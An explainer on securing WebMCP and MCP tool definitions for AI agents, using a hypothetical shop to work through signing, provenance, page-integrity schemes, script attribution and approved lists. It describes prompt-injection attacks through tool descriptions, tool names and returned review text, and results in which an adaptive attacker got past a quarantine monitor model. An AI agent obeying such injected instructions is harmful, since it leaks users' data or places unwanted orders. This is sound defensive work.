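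The other benefit is that a signed definition can serve as evidence. The customer could save it, and a bank or consumer organisation could check it months later, which HTTPS doesn't allow. If `add_to_basket` charges her card, she can prove that Fernhill, or someone with its key, approved a description that said it wouldn't, though she would still need to prove what the tool did. Such evidence might make an established shop more careful, but a fraudster who plans to abandon the domain within a week has less reason to worry.

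### Which of the five failures signing would stop

Signing works best for detecting changes that someone without the key makes to a definition after it is signed. To reject old signed versions, the agent also needs version numbers and a way to learn which version is current. Fernhill can sign its own changes, so the agent needs a pinned definition to detect those. Neither signing nor pinning detects a change that affects only the page's code or the server.

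Signing would also stop some third-party registration. The chat widget on Fernhill's page doesn't have the signing key, so an agent that expected signed tools could reject a new tool from the widget or an altered copy of `add_to_basket`. It would still accept an exact copy of Fernhill's signed definition attached to the widget's own function. The model would then send only the product and quantity that the real tool takes, but the widget's function would run with the page's full authority and could do much more with the customer's account.

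Verification fails if an intruder adds a hidden instruction or false description to a signed definition. But if Fernhill wrote it, the signature is valid and proves only that Fernhill is responsible for it.

Signing a tool does not protect an agent from malicious text in the tool's output. If Fernhill also signed each list of search results, the agent could verify that the list came from Fernhill's site, but the list would still contain the malicious customer review.

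## Provenance records for software packages and web pages

If Fernhill signs `add_to_basket`, the signature shows that someone with Fernhill's key approved the definition, but not which source code the shop's tools came from or which machine assembled them. A provenance record gives that information. For a software package, it links the finished file to an exact version of the source code and to the process that built it.

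People usually review source code but install a built package, so the link between the two matters. Malware on a developer's laptop could add code to the package after the review, and the developer might then unknowingly sign the altered package. If the project normally builds its packages on an independent service, a provenance record lets users notice that this one was built somewhere else.

### One release, step by step

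Suppose Fernhill keeps the code for its tools in a public GitHub repository and publishes it on npm as `fernhill-tools`, so that other lamp shops can use it. The release relies on Sigstore, which lets developers sign software without keeping a permanent key. It also relies on SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which defines what a provenance record contains and grades the services that produce one.

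1. A Fernhill developer starts the release. GitHub's machines then run a *workflow*, a stored list of build commands.
2. GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, a signed message containing the repository, the workflow file and the branch.
3. A signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to this workflow and expires within minutes.
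4. The program hashes the finished package and signs a statement that links the hash to the source. It then discards the private key.
5. The program enters the signed statement in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones unnoticed.
6. The workflow uploads the package and the statement to npm.

In simplified form, the statement looks like this:

```
package      fernhill-tools 2.4.0
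sha512       9f3c27...e1
repository   github.com/fernhill/shop-tools
commit       7b1e04...
workflow     release.yml, branch main
builder      GitHub-hosted machine
```

The commit is the exact saved version of the source. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record can also include the build's parameters, its environment variables and the hashes of other packages used in the build. Developers call this kind of signed record an *attestation*.

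Fernhill has no permanent signing key for a thief to copy. It can also watch the log for releases it didn't make. According to PyPI (2024), the main registry for Python packages, the log helps against break-ins at PyPI itself and at the projects that publish there. But the log doesn't block releases, and it helps only if someone is watching it.

A user who downloads the package can hash it, verify the statement's signature and check that the repository is the one she expected. The last check is easy to forget, but it matters because an attacker can build a malicious package from his own repository and get a valid record that correctly links the two.

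The system also excludes a lot of software. npm offers provenance only for public packages with public source code (GitHub, 2023). Projects must also use a supported build service, and npm's *Generating provenance statements* lists GitHub Actions and GitLab. If Fernhill later made its repository private, npm would show an error next to the record, because nobody could follow the link.

### How many packages have a record

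Estimates of how many packages have provenance records vary widely. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry (npm, PyPI, RubyGems or Rust's crates.io). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

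The studies probably differ mainly in which packages they counted. Solarin and colleagues looked at whole registries, including packages not updated in years. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. His figure is more useful to someone choosing a popular, active package, though it still means almost half of such packages have no record.

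On PyPI, adoption of attestations depends largely on *trusted publishing*, in which the registry accepts uploads from a registered workflow instead of relying on a stored password or token. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default. When PyPI announced attestations in November 2024, 20 of its top 360 packages had uploaded any, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, a post on Python's discussion forum. In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing and that over 20% of the year's file uploads were made through it.

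An MCP server that comes as an npm or PyPI package can have an attestation too, but MCP doesn't require one. Shen and colleagues point out that an MCP client trusts a server based only on its web address or its location on the user's computer.

### Attacks that a missing record can reveal

On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. These versions had no provenance records, whereas earlier releases had come through the project's trusted publisher, so anyone who compared them could have seen that something was wrong.

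The package manager pnpm, which installs npm packages, can make this comparison automatically. Since November 2025 it has had an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and applied pnpm's rule to them. The rule flagged malicious releases in five, including attacks on axios and the build tool nx. In the other seven, the packages had never had provenance, so the rule had no earlier evidence to compare against.

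The rule also blocks legitimate releases. In July 2023, a maintainer of `semver`, which developers download about a billion times a week, manually published a security fix for an older version, without provenance. pnpm 10 rejects it as a "possible package takeover". In a test of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, pnpm couldn't install the latest version of 16 of them, and the `semver` fix caused 14 of these failures.

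Attackers could probably adapt, too, because pnpm checks whether a provenance record exists but not whether it comes from the project's usual repository. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule with the access they already had, in most cases by adding provenance from a repository of their own.

Comparing the full identity in each certificate is stricter, but it raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures. Many certificates include the release's own tag, so the identity changes with every version. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the share to 13.9%. An agent that checked the provenance of tools would also have to choose how much of the identity to compare, and the repository and workflow file seem a sensible minimum.

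### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, six weeks after the axios attack, attackers targeted TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. Unit 42, a security research group, calls them the first of their kind. In a similar attack on PyPI in 2024, two malicious versions of the `ultralytics` package came through the project's own workflow.

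SLSA (2026) describes how the TanStack attack worked. The attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and a workflow that measured file sizes ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges. The code left poisoned files in a cache of reusable files that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, code in the poisoned files read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory. The attacker used the token to sign and publish 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages.

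The attestations for the compromised TanStack packages listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a check of all three would have passed. But the two workflow runs that published the packages had failed. An alert for packages published by a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes, according to SLSA, but standard tools don't check for this. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the compromise from outside researchers.

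SLSA's Build Level 3 addresses this weakness. At Level 2, which npm's built-in provenance reaches, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing credentials, which would have stopped the poisoned cache. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

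Isolation would not have helped in the next major case, which Elastic Security Labs identified on 4 August 2026. Attackers compromised the maintainer of `keyv`, a storage library with over 600 million downloads in the previous month, and planted a worm in the source repository, according to the lab's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). The project's own pipeline then built and published the malicious code with authentic provenance. Zscaler, a security company, reports that the worm reached more than 400 packages.

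Zscaler describes the provenance of `keyv` 6.0.0 as Level 3. SLSA had rejected that label when reports applied it to TanStack, so it may be wrong here too. The level hardly matters for this attack, because even a fully isolated build would have packaged the attackers' code. The better defence is to check how changes enter the source. SLSA's newer Source Track records, for example, whether a change went through the required review.

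Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule flags none of these versions.

### Rebuilding a package to check its record

A user can also test a record by rebuilding the package from the same source and comparing the result with the published package. A clean rebuild of a poisoned TanStack package would have differed from the published one, but a rebuild of `keyv` from the poisoned commit would presumably have matched, because the malicious code was in the source.

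Solarin and colleagues tried this automatically on 34,005 packages. They counted a package as a match even if it differed in harmless parts, such as documentation. Judging by their npm figures, the whole process, from finding the source to matching the package, worked for about 27% of packages without provenance and 53% of those with it.

The provenance records explain little of this gap. When the researchers ignored them and searched for the source by other means, the success rate for the same npm packages fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have tidier release practices anyway.

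Most mismatches have innocent causes, most commonly a different version of a build tool. Some records also contain the wrong commit. A release workflow may update the version number, commit the change and publish the new commit, while the record contains the earlier commit that started the workflow. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but fairly weak evidence of an attack.

### Applying the idea to web pages

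*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that most package signing schemes prove who built a package but not which registry distributed it. Websites have the opposite gap, because HTTPS shows that Fernhill's server sent the page but not where the page's code came from. A page also has no release that Fernhill could attach a record to.

Browser makers and website owners have tried four ways of fixing at least part of a web application in place:

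| Scheme | What is hashed | Who checks | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subresource Integrity | Each script or style sheet the page chooses to protect | The browser | Update the hash whenever a file changes |
| Isolated Web Apps | A signed bundle of the app's files | The browser, at installation and updates | Package and sign every version, and get users or administrators to install it |
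| Code Verify | The web app's code | A browser extension | Give an outside company the hashes for every version |
| WAICT | All the site's files of the protected types | The browser | Publish every version and keep its log proofs current |

**Subresource Integrity** is the simplest method. Under W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2025), Fernhill puts the expected hash next to the address of the chat widget's script, and the browser blocks the script if its hash differs. This would block a script that an intruder had changed on the widget maker's server, but also every legitimate update until Fernhill changed the hash. The method therefore suits a fixed version of a library better than a widget whose maker updates it without notice.

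Nothing protects the page that contains the hash, so an intruder on Fernhill's own server can replace both. A newer header, Integrity-Policy, lets a site require hashes for all its scripts, so that a developer can't forget one. Shopify funded the work, according to W3C TAG's *Integrity-Policy header for scripts*. Shopify also supplies tools to many storefronts, so it could be well placed to use hashes on the scripts that register those tools.

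**Isolated Web Apps** are packaged much like phone apps. The developer puts the app's files in a signed bundle, and Chrome derives the app's address from the developer's public key. The app can't load scripts from outside the bundle, so a reviewer can examine a fixed package, which ordinary websites don't provide. But someone has to install the app, which a customer who wants two lamps is unlikely to do, and Chrome has mainly offered the format on devices managed by organisations.

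**Code Verify** is a browser extension that Meta released in 2022, initially for WhatsApp's web version. WhatsApp gives the hashes of its code to Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites, and the extension warns users if the code in their browser doesn't match those hashes. An intruder on WhatsApp's servers can't change Cloudflare's copy of the hashes, but only people who have installed the extension get the warning.

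#### WAICT

Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) would build such checks into browsers. Rosenberg, who helped write the design at Cloudflare, describes it in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*.

Fernhill would first make a manifest, a list of hashes for the files on its site. A policy in the manifest determines which types of file the browser must check. In Rosenberg's example, the browser rejects an unlisted script before running it. Fernhill then adds the manifest's hash to a public log, in which each entry depends on the one before. If *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ are the hashes of three successive manifests and *H* is the hash function, the log computes:

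```
C1 = H(M1)
C2 = H(C1, M2)
C3 = H(C2, M3)
```

Changing the first manifest would change all three results. To prove that the second manifest is in the log, Fernhill supplies C1, M2 and M3. The browser computes C3 from these and compares it with a copy it trusts.

The trusted copy comes from *witnesses*, independent organisations that sign each new version of the log after checking that it only adds to the old one. A transparency service collects the latest results from many sites in one tree, and the witnesses sign the top of the tree so that they don't have to check every site separately. Fernhill's server sends the proofs and signatures with the page, so the customer's browser doesn't have to tell anyone else which shop she is visiting.

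An intruder could try to switch the system off for a site. Browsers would therefore carry a list of participating sites and expect proofs from them, and leaving the system would create a public record. Rosenberg also suggests a waiting period, perhaps 24 hours, before a browser accepts a site's departure. During that period, the intruder could serve only logged code or a broken site.

The upkeep looks modest for a large company but less so for a lamp shop like Fernhill, which would have to store a copy of every file it published and log a new manifest before each update. If witness signatures lasted a week, Fernhill would also have to fetch new ones every week, even if nothing on the site had changed. The shared tree would take up only about 26 gigabytes for 100 million sites.

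*Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* (Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues, 2026), a joint presentation with Meta, Mozilla and others, lists encrypted messaging, password managers and online voting as uses. These applications have a stronger reason than most shops to accept the extra work.

WAICT is still an experiment. In May, Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced a prototype in Nightly, the test version of Firefox, where it is off by default. The specifications were still drafts in June, according to Huigens (2026). The Firefox code on Searchfox includes a "report" mode, in which the browser reports a failed check but still loads the file, so a site could look for mistakes before enforcing the rules.

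Hashing scripts is useful for WebMCP mainly because one script can contain both a tool's definition and its function. A hash of Fernhill's script would cover the code after `execute` as well as the words "Does not place an order", whereas a signature on the definition alone would not cover the code. But the script could still fetch a description from Fernhill's server and register it, and the policy in Rosenberg's example, which covers scripts and compiled code, would not check that text. A W3C list of open issues also includes how WAICT should treat code that modifies the page.

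WAICT shows that Fernhill published the code, but not which repository or developer it came from, so strictly speaking it does not supply provenance either. Rosenberg describes WEBCAT, an add-on from the Freedom of the Press Foundation that fills part of this gap by letting a site announce which developers have signed its manifest through Sigstore.

### A public log of tool definitions

Nobody appears to have proposed a public log of the tools that each website offers. The nearest suggestion is in a February 2026 mailing-list message, in which Ramos (2026), a co-chair of another W3C community group, recommended adapting verifiable credentials for WebMCP. These would be signed digital statements about who created or validated a tool. The design below is an inference from Sigstore and WAICT.

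For each tool, the log would record Fernhill's origin, the full definition, its hash and the dates Fernhill added and withdrew it. Fernhill would make the entry before its page registered the tool, then send the agent a proof with the definition. The agent would reject a definition that wasn't in the log. WAICT manifests already have room for additional information, so Fernhill might be able to put the tool hashes there instead of joining a second system.

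Such a log could expose things that are invisible today. Fernhill's staff could find a tool that an intruder had added. A researcher could see that the description of `add_to_basket` had changed on Tuesday. A dishonest shop that wanted to show one customer a special description would have to publish it where anyone could read it. After finding a hidden instruction on one site, a security firm could search every other site for the same words.

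Discovery might come too late for the first customers, so an agent could wait a day before accepting a new definition. The 41 malicious package releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. However, researchers and automated scanners already watch npm closely. A day's delay would achieve much less for a small shop whose log nobody reads, and it would also hold back Fernhill's corrections.

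Personalised tools are harder to log. Suppose Fernhill offers a tool described as "Reorder the green desk lamp for Anna Berg". Logging the text would publish Anna's purchase. Logging only the hash wouldn't hide it reliably, because someone could guess likely names and products and hash each guess. Thousands of such entries would also make the log useless to reviewers. Rosenberg similarly argues that auditors could manage eight current versions of a website but not 100,000.

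Fernhill could instead use a general description, "Reorder a previous purchase", and return Anna's purchases when the agent calls the tool. If the description had to vary, the log could hold a template with a gap for the product name. The gap would have to accept only restricted values, such as a number or a choice from a published list, because free text could contain an instruction.

Tools that appear partway through a visit are easier to handle. The log would list the tools a site may offer, not the ones available at a given moment, so it could include the filter in Cloudflare's hotel example before anyone searched for Paris. This would not work for a site whose software writes new tools for each task, and an agent would have to refuse those tools or treat them as unlogged.

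### Provenance against the five failures

Provenance is most useful for detecting later changes. A record for each release shows which source version a package came from, and a web log would preserve old definitions that a site's operator might want to hide. WAICT would extend this protection to the scripts in the page. It would still not detect a change on Fernhill's server that made `add_to_basket` start placing orders.

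Hashes would also stop some third-party scripts from registering tools. The browser would refuse the chat widget if an intruder had changed it after Fernhill recorded its hash. The browser would still accept a widget that was malicious from the start, or one that fetched new tool descriptions as data, because the script would match the recorded hash.

A hidden instruction can have perfect provenance, as the malicious code in `keyv` did. Publishing the definition would let outsiders look for the instruction, but the agent would remain exposed until someone found it. False descriptions are harder to find in a log because the text may look ordinary. If Fernhill also published its tools' source code, a reviewer could compare the description with the function, though probably not with the private code on the server.

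These records can show where Fernhill's search tool came from, but they don't cover contaminated output, such as what a stranger has written in a review that the tool returns.

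## Which party on a page registered the tool

A tool's origin doesn't show whether Fernhill's own code or the visitor counter on the same page registered it. Browsers follow the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website's pages from reading another's data but doesn't separate the scripts within a page. This is reasonable for many purposes, since Fernhill chose to load the counter. But a shop that hires a company to count its visitors hasn't asked it to write checkout tools.

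### Tools from platforms and networks

Some outside tool suppliers are legitimate. Shopify writes the ten tools on its Liquid storefronts, including their names and descriptions. One, `proceed_to_checkout`, takes the customer to the checkout with her current basket but doesn't complete the purchase. Search Engine Journal noted in August that Shopify's documentation doesn't cover whether merchants can turn off individual tools or edit their descriptions. If Fernhill used Shopify, its owner might never have read the tool descriptions that her site gives to agents.

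Cloudflare has a developer preview that adds tools to a site without changing the site's code, so a search of Fernhill's source code would not find them. The site's owner turns the preview on in Cloudflare's dashboard. Cloudflare then inserts one line into each page as it is sent to the visitor. That line loads a "bridge" script, which registers the selected sets of tools. The script's address is on the site's own origin, so a browser that recorded each script's address would attribute the script to Fernhill.

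| Who supplies the tool | Who agreed to it | Origin the browser reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill's developers | Fernhill | Fernhill's |
| Shopify | Fernhill, by choosing the platform | Fernhill's |
| Cloudflare's bridge | Fernhill, in the dashboard | Fernhill's |
| A chat widget loaded as a script | Fernhill agreed to the widget, but perhaps not to its tools | Fernhill's |
| An intruder who altered the widget | Nobody | Fernhill's |
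| A booking service in a frame | Fernhill, in the frame's settings | The booking service's |

Shopify and Cloudflare could vouch for their tools better than most shops, because they write both the descriptions and the code that runs in the browser. WebMCP gives them no way to do so. An agent might recognise Shopify's tools by their wording, but a fraudster could copy that wording onto an unrelated site. Fernhill can vouch that it chose these suppliers, but for little else if it has never inspected their tools.

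### Issue 159

In the WebMCP group, Yoav Weiss of Shopify raised the problem of outside scripts as issue 159, "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context". "3P" means third-party, and the top-level context is the main page, not the frames inside it.

The group had already dealt with part of this problem. In March, according to the W3C minutes, it dropped an early function, `provideContext()`, which let one script overwrite tools that another had registered. It had also agreed that an actor should not be able to withdraw a tool registered by someone else. But the browser can't tell the actors in a page apart, so on 19 March the group decided to require a script to hand back the tool's definition, including the same function, before it could withdraw the tool. Another script could copy the definition's text but wouldn't normally have the function.

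According to the W3C minutes of that meeting, Brandon Walderman, one of the draft's editors, objected that developers often write a tool's definition inline and keep no reference to it. The draft later switched to `AbortSignal`, which works on a similar principle in that only code holding the matching controller can send the signal.

The discussion of issue 159 on 16 April soon turned to frames. Dominic Farolino proposed a model based on `postMessage()`, a function that pages from different origins use to exchange messages. According to the W3C minutes, this left open who should see a frame's tools by default and whether the main page should be able to limit the frame's choice.

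Johann Hofmann wanted a frame's tools hidden by default from both the main page and the agent. He worried that a hostile site could embed a bank's page and try to persuade the visitor's agent to use the bank's transaction tools, without calling them itself. Weiss preferred to show the tools to agents but not to other origins. Hofmann also wanted the main page to stay in control, because a frame could offer a helpful tool at first and start misleading the agent later. Weiss saw no immediate use for such limits, though he wanted to leave room for them.

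The group settled on `exposedTo` and Permissions Policy, which govern frames and sharing between origins. These are useful, but they don't solve the problem in the issue's title, because the chat widget's script in Fernhill's main page can still register any tool.

Fernhill could put the widget in a frame instead. The group's main example was Calendly, a scheduling service that many sites embed this way. An agent might use its booking tools. Hofmann pointed out the security benefits of embedding a company's frame rather than its JavaScript, according to the W3C minutes of 2 April. The frame has its own origin, so the browser can attribute the tools to Calendly and prevent Calendly's code from accessing Fernhill's basket.

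Frames don't prevent deception. Hofmann had warned in March that an advertiser's frame could register a tool called "the real checkout tool", though the agent could at least see that the tool came from the advertiser. The agent would also have to handle two tools with the same name, one from the page and one from the frame. Khushal Sagar thought agents could handle this themselves, while another participant, Mark Foltz, wanted frames to give the model a hint about where their tools came from. Some scripts would also be hard to move into frames, such as a visitor counter that records clicks across the whole page.

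### What a hostile script can already do

A hostile script in the main page can already do anything the page can, which is an obvious objection to protecting tools there. Farolino raised a related point in February about a different proposal, which would have let sites choose which agents could use their tools. According to the W3C minutes, he asked how anyone could enforce it, since "it is all first-party script" and the same-origin policy can't separate one part from another.

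The objection is strong. Without registering a tool, the chat widget could read the customer's basket or use her login to place an order. If it could reach the `basket.add` function that Fernhill's `add_to_basket` calls, it could replace that function with its own. The agent would then correctly learn that Fernhill had registered the tool, but the order would still go wrong.

But the objection is incomplete, because the agent may have information that the widget can't read, such as the customer's email or what she told the agent about her health. A malicious tool can request that information. Attribution is therefore more useful for deciding what data to give a tool than for protecting the customer's Fernhill account.

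### WebMCP-Phalanx: what the browser enforces

The most detailed design for attribution is *WebMCP-Phalanx*, which Lee and colleagues published on 26 August 2026. In the first of its two layers, the browser controls who can change a tool and labels each tool by fixed rules. In the second, a language model reads what the tools contain. The assumed attacker is a compromised advertising or analytics script that runs in the main page and may load before or after the site's own code. The design does not cover browser extensions.

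When Fernhill's script registers `add_to_basket`, the browser stores the tool where page scripts can't reach it and gives the script an unforgeable credential. A script must present that credential to withdraw or replace the tool. If the chat widget tries without it, the browser returns an error. Like a cloakroom ticket, the credential proves possession but doesn't identify the holder.

The browser then gives the tool one of three labels:

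- **Green** means that the tool has a valid credential and has behaved as declared. The agent can use it directly.
- **Yellow** means that the tool has a valid credential but says it changes something on the page. It gets a light check first.
- **Red** means that the tool has no legitimate origin or that the browser has caught it misbehaving. The system quarantines or blocks it, and may ask the user.

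The browser can change a tool's label while the tool runs, based on outgoing requests and changes to the page. If a tool declared read-only sends a request, its label turns red, and the agent receives the new label with the tool's output, after the data has already left. The rule in this example is also too strict for ordinary shops, because Fernhill's product search is read-only but has to contact Fernhill's server. A workable version would need to account for which requests are normal for each tool.

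Labels also cover the text that tools return. Many websites switch views without loading a new page, and tools from the old view can remain available. Under Phalanx, each tool has a declared scope, either the whole session or the current view, and the browser removes the tool when that scope ends. Lee and colleagues tested an attack in which a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the agent moved to another page reduced this only to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's conversation. When the system also invalidated the labels on the old text, the rate fell to zero and the agent completed every task.

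#### From 100% to 0%

In the main test, attacks that withdrew or overwrote a legitimate tool succeeded in all 20 runs without the credentials and in none with them. Every attempt to forge a credential also failed. The credential check doesn't use a language model, so clever wording can't defeat it.

The improvement may not be the same size in browsers. The researchers tested a polyfill based on the draft of 17 June, and the group had moved to `AbortSignal` by then. A script that keeps its controller private already has some protection against other scripts, so the starting rate in a browser that follows the draft might be well below 100%.

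A polyfill is also easier to attack, because other scripts can tamper with the functions it depends on. Farolino predicted in March that scripts would replace `registerTool()` with their own versions if the browser offered no way to list tools. A widget that did so before Fernhill's code ran might intercept Fernhill's credentials. Phalanx's polyfill saves clean copies of the browser's functions in advance, but a browser could protect them before any page script started. Even then, a careless site could leak its credential or provide a function that withdraws tools for any caller.

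A more serious gap is that names still go to whoever registers them first. If the chat widget registers `add_to_basket` before Fernhill does, the widget gets a valid credential for that name. Fernhill can't remove the impostor, because the rule that protects honest tools also protects this one. Taking a name first worked in every run of the researchers' June experiment, and the fall to 0% doesn't include this attack.

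The credentials also don't show who registered a tool. The browser would issue a credential to a malicious script on the same terms as to Fernhill's script, so every tool that registers successfully passes the credential part of the label.

Lee and colleagues conclude that page code can't fix this, and recommend two additions to WebMCP. First, the browser should record which script registered each tool, because a hostile script can fake the clues that JavaScript provides. Second, each site should declare which scripts it trusts, which they compare to Content Security Policy, where a site lists where its scripts may come from. The declaration is needed because the browser can detect that Fernhill loaded the widget, but not whether Fernhill trusts it to offer tools.

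They tested neither addition, but together the two would come much closer to real attribution than the credentials do. Fernhill could authorise its own script and Cloudflare's bridge, and the browser would then reject tools from the chat widget. The widget's tools could still get around the list. If Fernhill's developers had copied the widget's code into their own script file, the browser would treat it as Fernhill's. A hostile widget might also find and call a Fernhill function that registers tools on request.

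### WebMCP-Phalanx: what a second model judges

The second layer splits the agent into a privileged agent, which can call tools, and a quarantine agent, which reads suspicious material but can't call anything. The quarantine agent checks a tool's description and input schema before the privileged agent sees them, and later checks the text the tool returns. Page scripts can't observe how the quarantine agent reaches its decisions.

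Lee and colleagues compared this with simpler defences, using the same language model for both agents so that a stronger model couldn't explain the results. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data. Each figure below is out of 80 runs:

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned text |
|---|---|---|
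| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Removing text by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
| Quarantine agent reads the text | 0 | 2 |

The labels had almost no effect because the malicious tools had valid credentials. The researchers think the labels made results slightly worse for descriptions by marking malicious tools as trusted, but two extra successes in 80 runs could easily be chance.

Removing text by rule requires no judgement about its meaning, but it leaves the tool's name in place. In a separate test of attacks through descriptions, this defence stopped every attack when the tool's name had nothing to do with the task. Attacks succeeded in 55% of runs when the name came from the same field as the task, and in 70% when it sounded like an essential step. The quarantine agent stopped all of these attacks.

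The two attacks that got past the quarantine agent used a pair of tools, one to return the instruction and another to collect the data. The privileged agent called the second tool because of its name, before the first had returned anything to inspect.

The researchers measured how the defence affected task completion. With the quarantine agent, the system completed 56 of 80 tasks when attacked through descriptions and 61 without an attack. The difference isn't statistically significant, though a test of this size could miss a modest loss. Undefended agents completed 66 tasks under attack, more than they did without one, apparently because the malicious tool's name led them through more of the checkout. Using a second model to read definitions and results must also take extra time and computing power.

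No attack placed in a tool's description had succeeded, but a better-informed attacker got 15 of 16 attacks through, typically after one rewrite, by moving the bait from the description to the tool's name. This attacker knew the quarantine agent's instructions and learned after each attempt whether it had worked. Lee and colleagues suggest holding back every call until the system has checked all the text the agent can see, including names. This would stop the privileged agent from acting too early, but a name like `verify_delivery_address` looks harmless even to a model that reads it carefully.

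### What attribution does about the five failures

Attribution is the most effective defense against third-party registration. Frames already provide it for widgets that can run inside one. For scripts in the main page, the browser would need to record who registered each tool and check that record against a list from the site. On their own, Phalanx's credentials stop an outsider from replacing Fernhill's tool, but not from adding a new one or claiming a name before Fernhill does.

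The credentials also prevent some later changes, because only the party that registered a tool can replace it. Fernhill can still change its own tools, and Shopify and Cloudflare can change any they supply.

Attribution does not stop contaminated output, because the search tool was registered by Fernhill and the stranger who wrote the malicious review did not need to register a tool. Phalanx defends against such text with the quarantine agent and the text-removal rules.

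Attribution helps against hidden instructions and false descriptions only if the agent has reason to distrust their author. An agent that knew a tool came from the chat company could refuse to give it the customer's address. But if Fernhill, the shop the customer chose to visit, wrote the description itself, correct attribution would give the agent no reason to distrust it.

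## Approved lists: leaving the choice of sites to the agent's operator

An agent that knows Fernhill wrote `add_to_basket` still has to decide whether to trust Fernhill. With an approved list, the agent's operator makes that decision in advance. Any site may register any tool, but the agent uses only tools from sites on the list. The operator may be the company that makes the agent or an employer that deploys it, and some products let users approve sites themselves.

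Unlike an extension store, the agent's operator has no say in what Fernhill publishes. The operator controls only its own agent, and another company's agent may accept a shop that its own agent refuses. The operator doesn't have to inspect every tool. It can decide based on a contract with the supplier, the site's reputation, or whether the user's task needs the site.

### Attested admission for MCP servers

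Alfredo Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server over MCP. An ordinary MCP client would have given the agent every tool the server offered, including any that could delete the mailbox. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that first decides whether the agent may use a server and then limits which of that server's tools the agent may call. Metere designed it for MCP servers, not web pages.

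Suppose a hospital wants its agent to use an appointment server run by a software company. The company publishes a signed statement at a fixed address on the server:

```
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.clinic.appointments",
  "publisher": "clinic-software",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "PHI",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["appointments.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "clinic-software-2026",
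  "signature": "..."
}
```

The clearance is the most sensitive kind of data the server may handle, in this case protected health information. The company can sign the statement itself, but the signature counts only if the hospital has put the company's key on its list of trusted keys. The hospital also sets which clearance levels each key may be used to sign. The strict edition of Metere's software locks this list at startup, so a misled agent can't add an attacker's key.

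Before the agent's first call, the hospital's software fetches the statement and checks that:

1. the statement has the right format and is for an MCP server;
2. it names a signing key and has a signature;
3. the key is on the hospital's list;
4. the key has not expired;
5. the key may vouch for the stated clearance;
6. the signature matches the statement;
7. the clearance is high enough;
8. the server's host is one that the statement names, if it names any.

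Step 7 compares two numbers. Metere's healthcare scale runs from PUBLIC (0) through INTERNAL (1), PHI (2) and SENSITIVE-PHI (3) to RESEARCH-EMBARGOED (4), and a server passes if

```
rank(server's clearance) >= rank(required clearance)
```

If the hospital requires PHI, a server cleared for SENSITIVE-PHI passes and one cleared for INTERNAL fails. The hospital sets the required level when it registers the server, so the check doesn't examine the data in each call. It would not detect the agent sending a psychiatric record to a server that the hospital approved for ordinary appointments. Metere leaves that to a separate filter on outgoing data.

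Even when a server passes the clearance check, the agent can use only the tools on a closed list that the hospital keeps for that server, perhaps `find_slot` and `book_slot`. If the agent tries to call `cancel_all`, the software blocks the call before sending anything. It also repeats the clearance check on every call and keeps a tamper-evident log. The strict edition blocks a server that fails the check, while the open edition issues a warning and leaves the decision to the host program.

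The closed list limits which tools the agent can call, but apparently not which tools the model reads about, because the model still chooses from the server's own list. A hidden instruction in the description of the unlisted tool `cancel_all` could therefore cause the agent to misuse the approved tool `book_slot`. An operator could prevent this by removing unlisted tools before the model sees them.

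#### Why the clearance belongs to the server

A clearance level sets where data may go, and every tool on the appointment server sends its data to the same company, so one level per server is a reasonable start. But one level is too coarse for a server that offers both a harmless public search and a tool for sending restricted documents, which is Metere's own example. He calls separate levels for each tool a "natural refinement" and leaves them to a later version. Until then, an operator can allow or refuse a tool but can't allow it for public data only.

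#### What the tests showed

All 48 of Metere's tests passed. They included 31 attempts to get an unlisted tool past the gate with tricks such as changed capitals or invisible characters, and 12 invalid statements. A larger test used a language model, Llama 3.2, to invent attacks. The software refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged statements the model produced, and it sent nothing over the network.

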